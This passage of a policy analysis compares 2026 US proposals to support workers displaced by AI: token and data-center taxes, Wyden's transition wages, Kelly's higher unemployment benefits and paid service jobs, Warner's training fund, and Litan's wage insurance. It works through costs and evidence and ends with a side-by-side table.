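If companies lay people off because they are using far more AI, data centers should earn more and the tax should raise more. But tax revenue may not keep pace with layoffs if AI companies find ways to do the same work with less computing, or if computing prices fall because too many firms have built data centers. If AI investment crashed, revenue could drop just as technology companies were laying off thousands of people.

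Casar's bill would deal with this directly by taxing tokens, the small units of data that AI models process, at a rate tied to the unemployment rate. The revenue would pay for work in areas such as housing construction and child care, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). But the tax rate would also rise in a recession unrelated to AI, when many of the businesses using AI could least afford to pay more.

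Another option is a reserve, which states already try to build for regular benefits. Suppose the excise tax raised $3 billion a year and transition wages for 50,000 people cost $1.2 billion a year. After four years, the fund would hold about $7.2 billion. If 500,000 people then enrolled in a single year, the fund and that year's revenue would cover about $10.2 billion of the $12.1 billion cost. Congress would need to find the remaining $1.9 billion or so. With the reserve spent, a second year like that would fall about $9 billion short.

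Someone who has just started a nine-month course can't wait for Congress to make up a shortfall in the tax. The payments would be safer if the law guaranteed them to everyone who qualified and used general revenue to cover any shortfall. Trade Adjustment Assistance worked in a similar way, with no cap on income support.

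## Three rival plans from 2026

Wyden's transition wages would go to people who have lost a job to AI and are retraining. Three other plans from 2026 would also help displaced workers. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona wants to raise unemployment benefits and create paid work experience, and Senator Mark Warner of Virginia wants to pay for courses. The economist Robert Litan has proposed "transition insurance" in an article for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

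### Kelly: higher benefits and paid work

Senator Mark Kelly introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on 24 September 2026, a month before Wyden released his draft. It would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of a worker's former wage for 26 weeks, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). The cause of the layoff doesn't seem to matter, so a cook whose restaurant closed would probably get the same percentage as a translator replaced by software. In Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), the civil rights leader Al Sharpton says the stronger safety net is for people who lose work through no fault of their own, which is the ordinary test for unemployment insurance.

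Wyden's bill has the same two minimums for regular benefits, 75% and 26 weeks, but caps payments at the state maximum. In a state with an average wage of $1,400, the worker who had earned $1,500 a week would get $933. Roll Call mentions no maximum in Kelly's bill. Without one, the same worker would get $1,125 a week, or $29,250 over 26 weeks. If states could keep their present maximums, Florida would still pay at most $275 a week, which is less than 75% of earnings for anyone who had made more than about $367.

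Roll Call doesn't mention any extra weeks for people in training, so a nine-month course would still outlast the benefits. Kelly would instead fund paid service jobs that lead to careers that depend on human judgment, trust or physical presence, presumably including care work and teaching. Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, says these jobs could give experience to entry-level workers whom AI is squeezing out. They could therefore help graduates who never get hired and so couldn't claim transition wages. People in these jobs would also earn a wage while they learn, so they would avoid much of the loss that Washington State's trainees suffered.

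The money would come from an AI Horizon Fund, which Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) describes as a dedicated federal trust fund. Three new taxes on the largest technology companies would feed it:

- a tax on digital advertising revenue
- a tax on AI use, based on the data that AI systems generate
- a tax on the "excess profits" of AI companies

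Congress would start the fund with $30 billion, which the fund would repay over time. A council of AI experts, including some from labor and higher education, would oversee it.

The profits tax would raise nothing from AI companies that lose money. Advertising revenue is steadier but has little to do with layoffs. The tax on use would track job losses most closely, because a company that gives more work to AI will usually generate more data. Kelly's office did not immediately respond when Roll Call asked how much the taxes would raise.

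The higher benefits would be expensive. Suppose today's benefits replace about 40% of lost wages, the middle of the range that the Peter G. Peterson Foundation gives for the states. The Congressional Budget Office expects regular benefits to cost $43.4 billion in fiscal 2026, so the extra cost of a 75% rate would be roughly:

$43.4 billion × (75 ÷ 40 − 1) = $38 billion a year

At that rate, $30 billion would last about nine months. State maximums would lower the cost, while longer benefits in states like Florida would raise it. Transition wages for 100,000 people would cost $2.4 billion.

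But transition wages only help people who enroll in a course, while Kelly's plan pays from the first week and leaves workers free to take a job. That is a large advantage, because most mid-career people who retrained in Washington State ended up with less money than similar claimants who did not.

Supporters of Wyden's bill can reply that Kelly's payments stop after 26 weeks, when someone whose occupation has disappeared may need more time. Wyden's bill also sets similar minimum standards, and its extra weeks would be added to them. This is a good answer on the length of benefits but not on who pays, since Wyden would leave employers to fund the higher regular benefits, whereas Kelly would charge technology companies.

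Kelly's bill had no co-sponsors when Roll Call reported on it. Its supporters outside Congress include the presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers, and Jon Shirley, a former president of Microsoft.

### Warner: tuition without a weekly income

Warner's bill, S. 5055, the *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would create a five-year fund. The fund could pay for courses, which transition wages don't cover, through individual training accounts. Local workforce agencies would run the accounts and pay approved training providers directly. Providers would have to report course costs and how many trainees finish, find work and earn more.

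Workers would not normally receive a weekly payment. The Labor Department would provide support such as housing, child care and transportation, but the bill sets no amounts. It also allows a "limited" set of pilot projects, which could include unemployment benefits or wage insurance. Most workers would have to live on regular unemployment benefits, savings or a partner's income while they studied.

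No worker would have to show that AI was the "sole or primary cause" of their difficulties. The Secretary of Labor would instead use data such as unemployment claims, wage records and hiring trends to decide which groups get priority. These groups include:

- people receiving unemployment benefits
- recent graduates and entry-level workers who face a weak job market
- people whose hours, earnings or opportunities have fallen substantially
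- workers in occupations, industries or regions exposed to technological change

A freelance translator who had lost half their clients could qualify without ever having lost a job. A translator whose small agency closed because a competitor used AI could also qualify. Neither would need evidence about anyone else's software.

The drawback is that almost everyone gets priority. About 5.4 million people began drawing unemployment benefits in fiscal 2025. The Tax Foundation expects the bill to raise $6.9 billion in 2027. If the fund received all of that money and divided it among 5.4 million people, each would get about $1,300. By comparison, Trade Adjustment Assistance spent about $13,000 on training benefits for each worker in training. Local agencies would have to turn most people away or pay for very short courses.

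The money for training accounts also wouldn't necessarily go where AI was causing layoffs, because each area's share would match its share of existing federal workforce funding. A city that suddenly lost thousands of software jobs would get no more from these accounts until its share of that funding rose.

A separate set of grants would help students and employed people earn degrees or other credentials in occupations that need workers. Recipients would pay a third of the cost when they enrolled and another third if they dropped out. The rule would discourage people from signing up carelessly, but it would be harsh on those who left because they ran out of money, as some trainees in Washington State did.

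Warner would also pay employers to keep workers or move them to other jobs. If a call center needs only 56 of its 100 agents after installing an AI system, a grant could help it retrain some of the other 44 for different work in the company. The employer would have to sign an agreement with the Labor Department that set targets, required it to consult the workers, and covered pay for those who moved. The government could recover the money if the employer broke the agreement.

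Helping people before a layoff has the advantage of keeping them paid throughout. But some employers would have moved their staff to other jobs without a grant, as Salesforce did, and paying those employers would mostly save them money.

#### The board, the data and the money

A National Workforce Transition Board, headed by the Secretary of Labor, would advise the government on how to spend the fund. A third of its appointed members would come from business, a third from labor, and a third from government, workforce boards and colleges. Every year, the board would identify the occupations and places AI is most likely to change, forecast which skills employers will need, and assess whether training programs are working.

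The bill would also give states grants to add job titles, hours and work locations to their wage records. This could be one of its most useful parts. With job titles, a state could see whether former bookkeepers were finding bookkeeping jobs, moving to other occupations or disappearing from the payroll records. Agencies could use that information to decide who needs a new occupation, whatever caused the layoffs.

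Warner would raise money by ending bonus depreciation (the early tax deduction for equipment) for AI data centers, rather than by creating a new tax. A data center would count if it had at least one graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI, and used at least 20% of its capacity for AI. Each year the Treasury would move the extra revenue from the previous 12 months into the fund.

That makes the money slow to arrive. The Labor Department would have to give Congress a first report on labor market data 90 days after the bill became law, and pay for the work from a fund that would probably still be empty unless Congress added money separately. Even when the fund had money, the department could spend only what Congress allowed in its spending laws. A worker on a two-year course would have reason to worry about both the delay and the spending limits.

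Ending bonus depreciation mostly makes companies pay tax sooner, so part of the revenue would not be new. The fund would close after five years, so it would collect the early gains while the general budget bore the later losses. Wyden's tax package would also end bonus depreciation for data centers, so if Congress passed both plans, it could count that revenue only once.

#### Courses or income?

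The *AI Disruption Plan* from Third Way, a centrist think tank, calls skills the most powerful defense against technological disruption. If that is right, Warner's plan has a clear advantage over transition wages, because it can pay for the course itself, even before a layoff. It also wouldn't spend money investigating whether AI caused each job loss.

One objection to Warner's plan is that free tuition doesn't cover living costs. A Florida worker could get a place on a nine-month course under the plan and still be unable to finish it, because their unemployment benefits would run out after 12 weeks.

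Both arguments are sound, and they support paying for tuition and living costs together, as Trade Adjustment Assistance did, but neither Senate bill would guarantee both.

Retraining's weak results are a problem for Warner's plan as well as Wyden's. Warner's best protection is a set of grants for partnerships between employers, unions, colleges and others. Local boards would give priority to partnerships that serve displaced workers, involve unions, or have employers who commit to interview or hire people who complete the training. These priorities reduce the risk that workers train for jobs nobody is offering, though they don't guarantee anyone a job.

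### Litan's transition insurance and how wage insurance works

*A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026) adds details and costs to what Brookings calls a "novel strategy" for protecting workers from AI disruption. Litan had earlier worked on wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. In 2001 he and the economist Lori Kletzer proposed offering it to displaced workers whether or not they had lost their jobs because of imports. Workers would receive up to $10,000 a year, starting only when they found a new job and ending two years after the layoff.

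The example here uses those 2001 terms and replaces half of the lost pay. The 2026 plan may set different ones. Suppose the worker who earned $1,500 a week finds a job that pays $1,000:

weekly payment = 50% × ($1,500 − $1,000) = $250

The worker's income would be $1,250 a week, or 83% of the old wage. Someone who started the new job 20 weeks after the layoff could receive $21,000 over 84 weeks, or $18,000 if the yearly limit ran from the date of the layoff. Someone who took 60 weeks to find the same job would get at most $11,000. The worker therefore loses money by waiting, whereas ordinary benefits stop when the worker takes a full-time job.

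The next table shows how much better off this worker would be each week after taking the $1,000 job, ignoring taxes and commuting costs.

| Benefits while unemployed | Weekly benefit | Gain from the job alone | Gain with wage insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida now | $275 | $725 | $975 |
| New Jersey now | $900 | $100 | $350 |
| Wyden's minimum | $933 | $67 | $317 |
| 75% with no state maximum | $1,125 | −$125 | $125 |

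Under Wyden's minimum standards, the worker would gain only $67 a week by going back to work. If Kelly's bill has no state maximum, they would lose $125 a week. States can stop paying people who refuse suitable work, but a job that pays a third less than the old one may not count as suitable, at least in the early weeks. Wage insurance would therefore complement higher unemployment benefits by giving the worker a reason to accept such a job.

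Wage insurance also needs much less investigation than transition wages, because an agency could work out the payment from two pay records without asking what role AI had played in the job loss. An event planner who quickly found similar work would receive nothing, because they would have no lost pay to replace, while a translator who had to start again in another occupation would receive a lot.

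#### The trade programme's version

Trade Adjustment Assistance offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 and over. Under the 2015 rules, it paid half of a worker's lost wages for up to two years, with a total limit of $10,000. The new job had to pay $50,000 a year or less.

The worker in the example would have narrowly missed out, because $1,000 a week is $52,000 a year, just above the $50,000 earnings limit. At $950 a week, or $49,400 a year, the same worker would have received $275 a week and reached the $10,000 benefit limit after about 36 weeks. Over two years, the worker would have lost $5,200 in wages but received $10,000 in wage insurance. A federal plan for AI could avoid this sudden cutoff by reducing the payment gradually as the new wage rose. It would also need a higher earnings limit, since many software developers and insurance analysts would earn more than $50,000 even after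 a large pay cut.

Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive studied this option in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024). They used Census Bureau records that link people to their employers to follow workers who lost jobs to trade shortly before or after turning 50. Only those who had turned 50 could get wage insurance. The two groups were otherwise very similar, so any later difference between them was probably an effect of the insurance.

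Workers eligible for wage insurance were more likely to have a job in the short run and earned more in total over the longer run. Most of the gain in earnings came from returning to work sooner, the opposite of the lock-in effect that cost Washington State's trainees so much.

The study also found that the programme paid for itself. A simple example shows how that can happen. If a New Jersey worker takes the $1,000 job one week sooner, the state saves $900 in benefits. If taxes take a fifth of the wage, the government also gains $200. A payment of $10,000 would then pay for itself if it brought people back to work about nine weeks sooner on average:

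$10,000 ÷ ($900 + $200) = 9.1 weeks

With Florida's $275 benefit, it would take about 21 weeks, and Florida pays benefits for only 12. Workers in the trade programme could draw up to 130 weeks of income, so the government could save far more when one took a job. The result may therefore not carry over to a programme for AI.

The study is strong evidence about people near age 50, because the comparison doesn't depend on who chose to apply. It is weaker evidence about 30-year-olds, who have more time to recover from a pay cut. It also doesn't show whether the insured workers took jobs that other people would have filled.

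#### A lower-paid job now, or training for a better one

For a worker who can find another job, wage insurance has better evidence behind it than transition wages do. It rewards people for going back to work, where they can learn a new occupation while an employer pays them. The cost per person could be similar. With payments limited to $10,000 a year, covering 100,000 workers would cost at most $2 billion over two years, compared with $2.4 billion for 26 weeks of transition wages at $933 a week. But a payment that doesn't require a course would probably attract many more people, and covering a million of them could cost up to $20 billion.

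The main objection to wage insurance is that it leaves the worker in the lower-paid job. When the payments end, the worker's income falls from $1,250 a week to $1,000. If training brought the same worker back to $1,500, the extra $500 a week could last for decades. Some occupations, such as nursing, also require a licence, so a translator who wanted to become a nurse would have to study first.

That objection holds only if training works, and in Washington training usually didn't raise pay. The objection is stronger for people under 36 with low earnings, who did better there than others. A sensible programme could offer long courses mainly to them, and wage insurance to older and better-paid workers.

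Another objection is that employers might offer less if they knew the government would make up part of the difference. The risk is greater if most applicants for a job have the insurance. An employer choosing between one insured applicant and nine uninsured ones would struggle to cut the advertised wage.

People who can't find any job would get nothing from wage insurance. This is a serious limit because Kaymak found that workers in occupations exposed to AI are taking longer to find work. The insurance can make a translator more willing to consider office or sales jobs, but it helps only if those employers are hiring.

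*Resilient by Design*, a paper by the economist Ioana Marinescu, proposes an "AI Adjustment Insurance" that would combine longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance for workers displaced by AI. Workers could try a course or a lower-paid job without losing all support, though the plan would still need a way to determine whom AI had displaced.

### If AI displaces millions of workers

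All these plans assume that most displaced workers can eventually find other work. Maria Monroe, writing for Equitable Growth in July 2026, argues that unemployment insurance alone would not be enough if AI caused very large job losses.

Unemployment benefits can support people between jobs, but can't teach them new skills or create openings in their occupations. If AI replaced similar work in several industries at once, many people with the same skills would compete for the remaining jobs. They would need more time to find work, and probably retraining, and their households would have to cut spending sharply when their benefits ended.

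The system also misses many people who need it. Monroe cites an analysis of 2026 data in which benefit claims did not rise with unemployment. She still wants higher and longer benefits and easier eligibility rules, but thinks even these reforms would fall short if AI restructured the whole labor market. She also suggests restoring the system's close link with the Employment Service, a New Deal programme that matched jobseekers with vacancies and advised them.

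Some rough arithmetic supports her point. Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Releases AI for America*, the plan that came before the bill, warned of up to 12 million job transitions by 2030. Suppose three million workers a year drew 26 weeks of transition wages at $933:

3 million × $24,258 = $72.8 billion a year

If all 12 million people claimed transition wages, the cost would be about $72 billion, well above the $43.4 billion that all regular unemployment benefits are expected to cost in fiscal 2026. A 2% tax on data centers could cover it only if they had $3.6 trillion in taxable receipts. The true cost would be lower because many of those people would move from one job to another without claiming benefits, but transition wages are still far from being a plan for mass unemployment.

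The rival plans would have problems too. Wage insurance helps only people who find new jobs, and Warner's courses depend on employers hiring people who complete them. Kelly's paid service jobs would work better, since the government can fund more of them when companies hire fewer people, but his taxes would have to raise far more than the fund's initial $30 billion.

*Resilient by Design* proposes an income guarantee if job losses are large and lasting, with less emphasis on getting people back to work. Senator Bernie Sanders's June 2026 bill could fund something similar. According to Roll Call, it would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in shares, that would give the government a 50% stake. A public fund would use the returns to pay dividends to taxpayers and support services such as health care.

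Monroe treats mass displacement as a possibility rather than a forecast. Her argument counts against relying on transition wages as the main protection if AI replaces millions of workers, but not against using them to help the smaller number losing jobs now. Congress could decide in advance what would trigger broader help, so that people who had used up their benefits would not have to wait for a new law.

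### The four plans side by side

The last column gives the 2001 terms of wage insurance that the worked example used.

| | Wyden's transition wages | Kelly | Warner | Litan and Kletzer's wage insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Workers retraining after losing a job to AI | People who qualify for unemployment insurance | Broad priority groups, without proof that AI was the main cause | Displaced workers who take a lower-paid job |
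| What they receive | A weekly payment, amount not announced | At least 75% of the former wage | Mainly training and support services | Part of the lost pay, up to $10,000 a year |
| For how long | Up to 26 weeks after regular benefits | 26 weeks | The fund lasts five years | Until two years after the layoff |
| Role of training | Required | Not required; separate paid service jobs | The main benefit | Not required |
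| Who pays | Not settled; possibly data centers | Large technology companies | The federal budget, using money from ending a data center tax break | The federal government |
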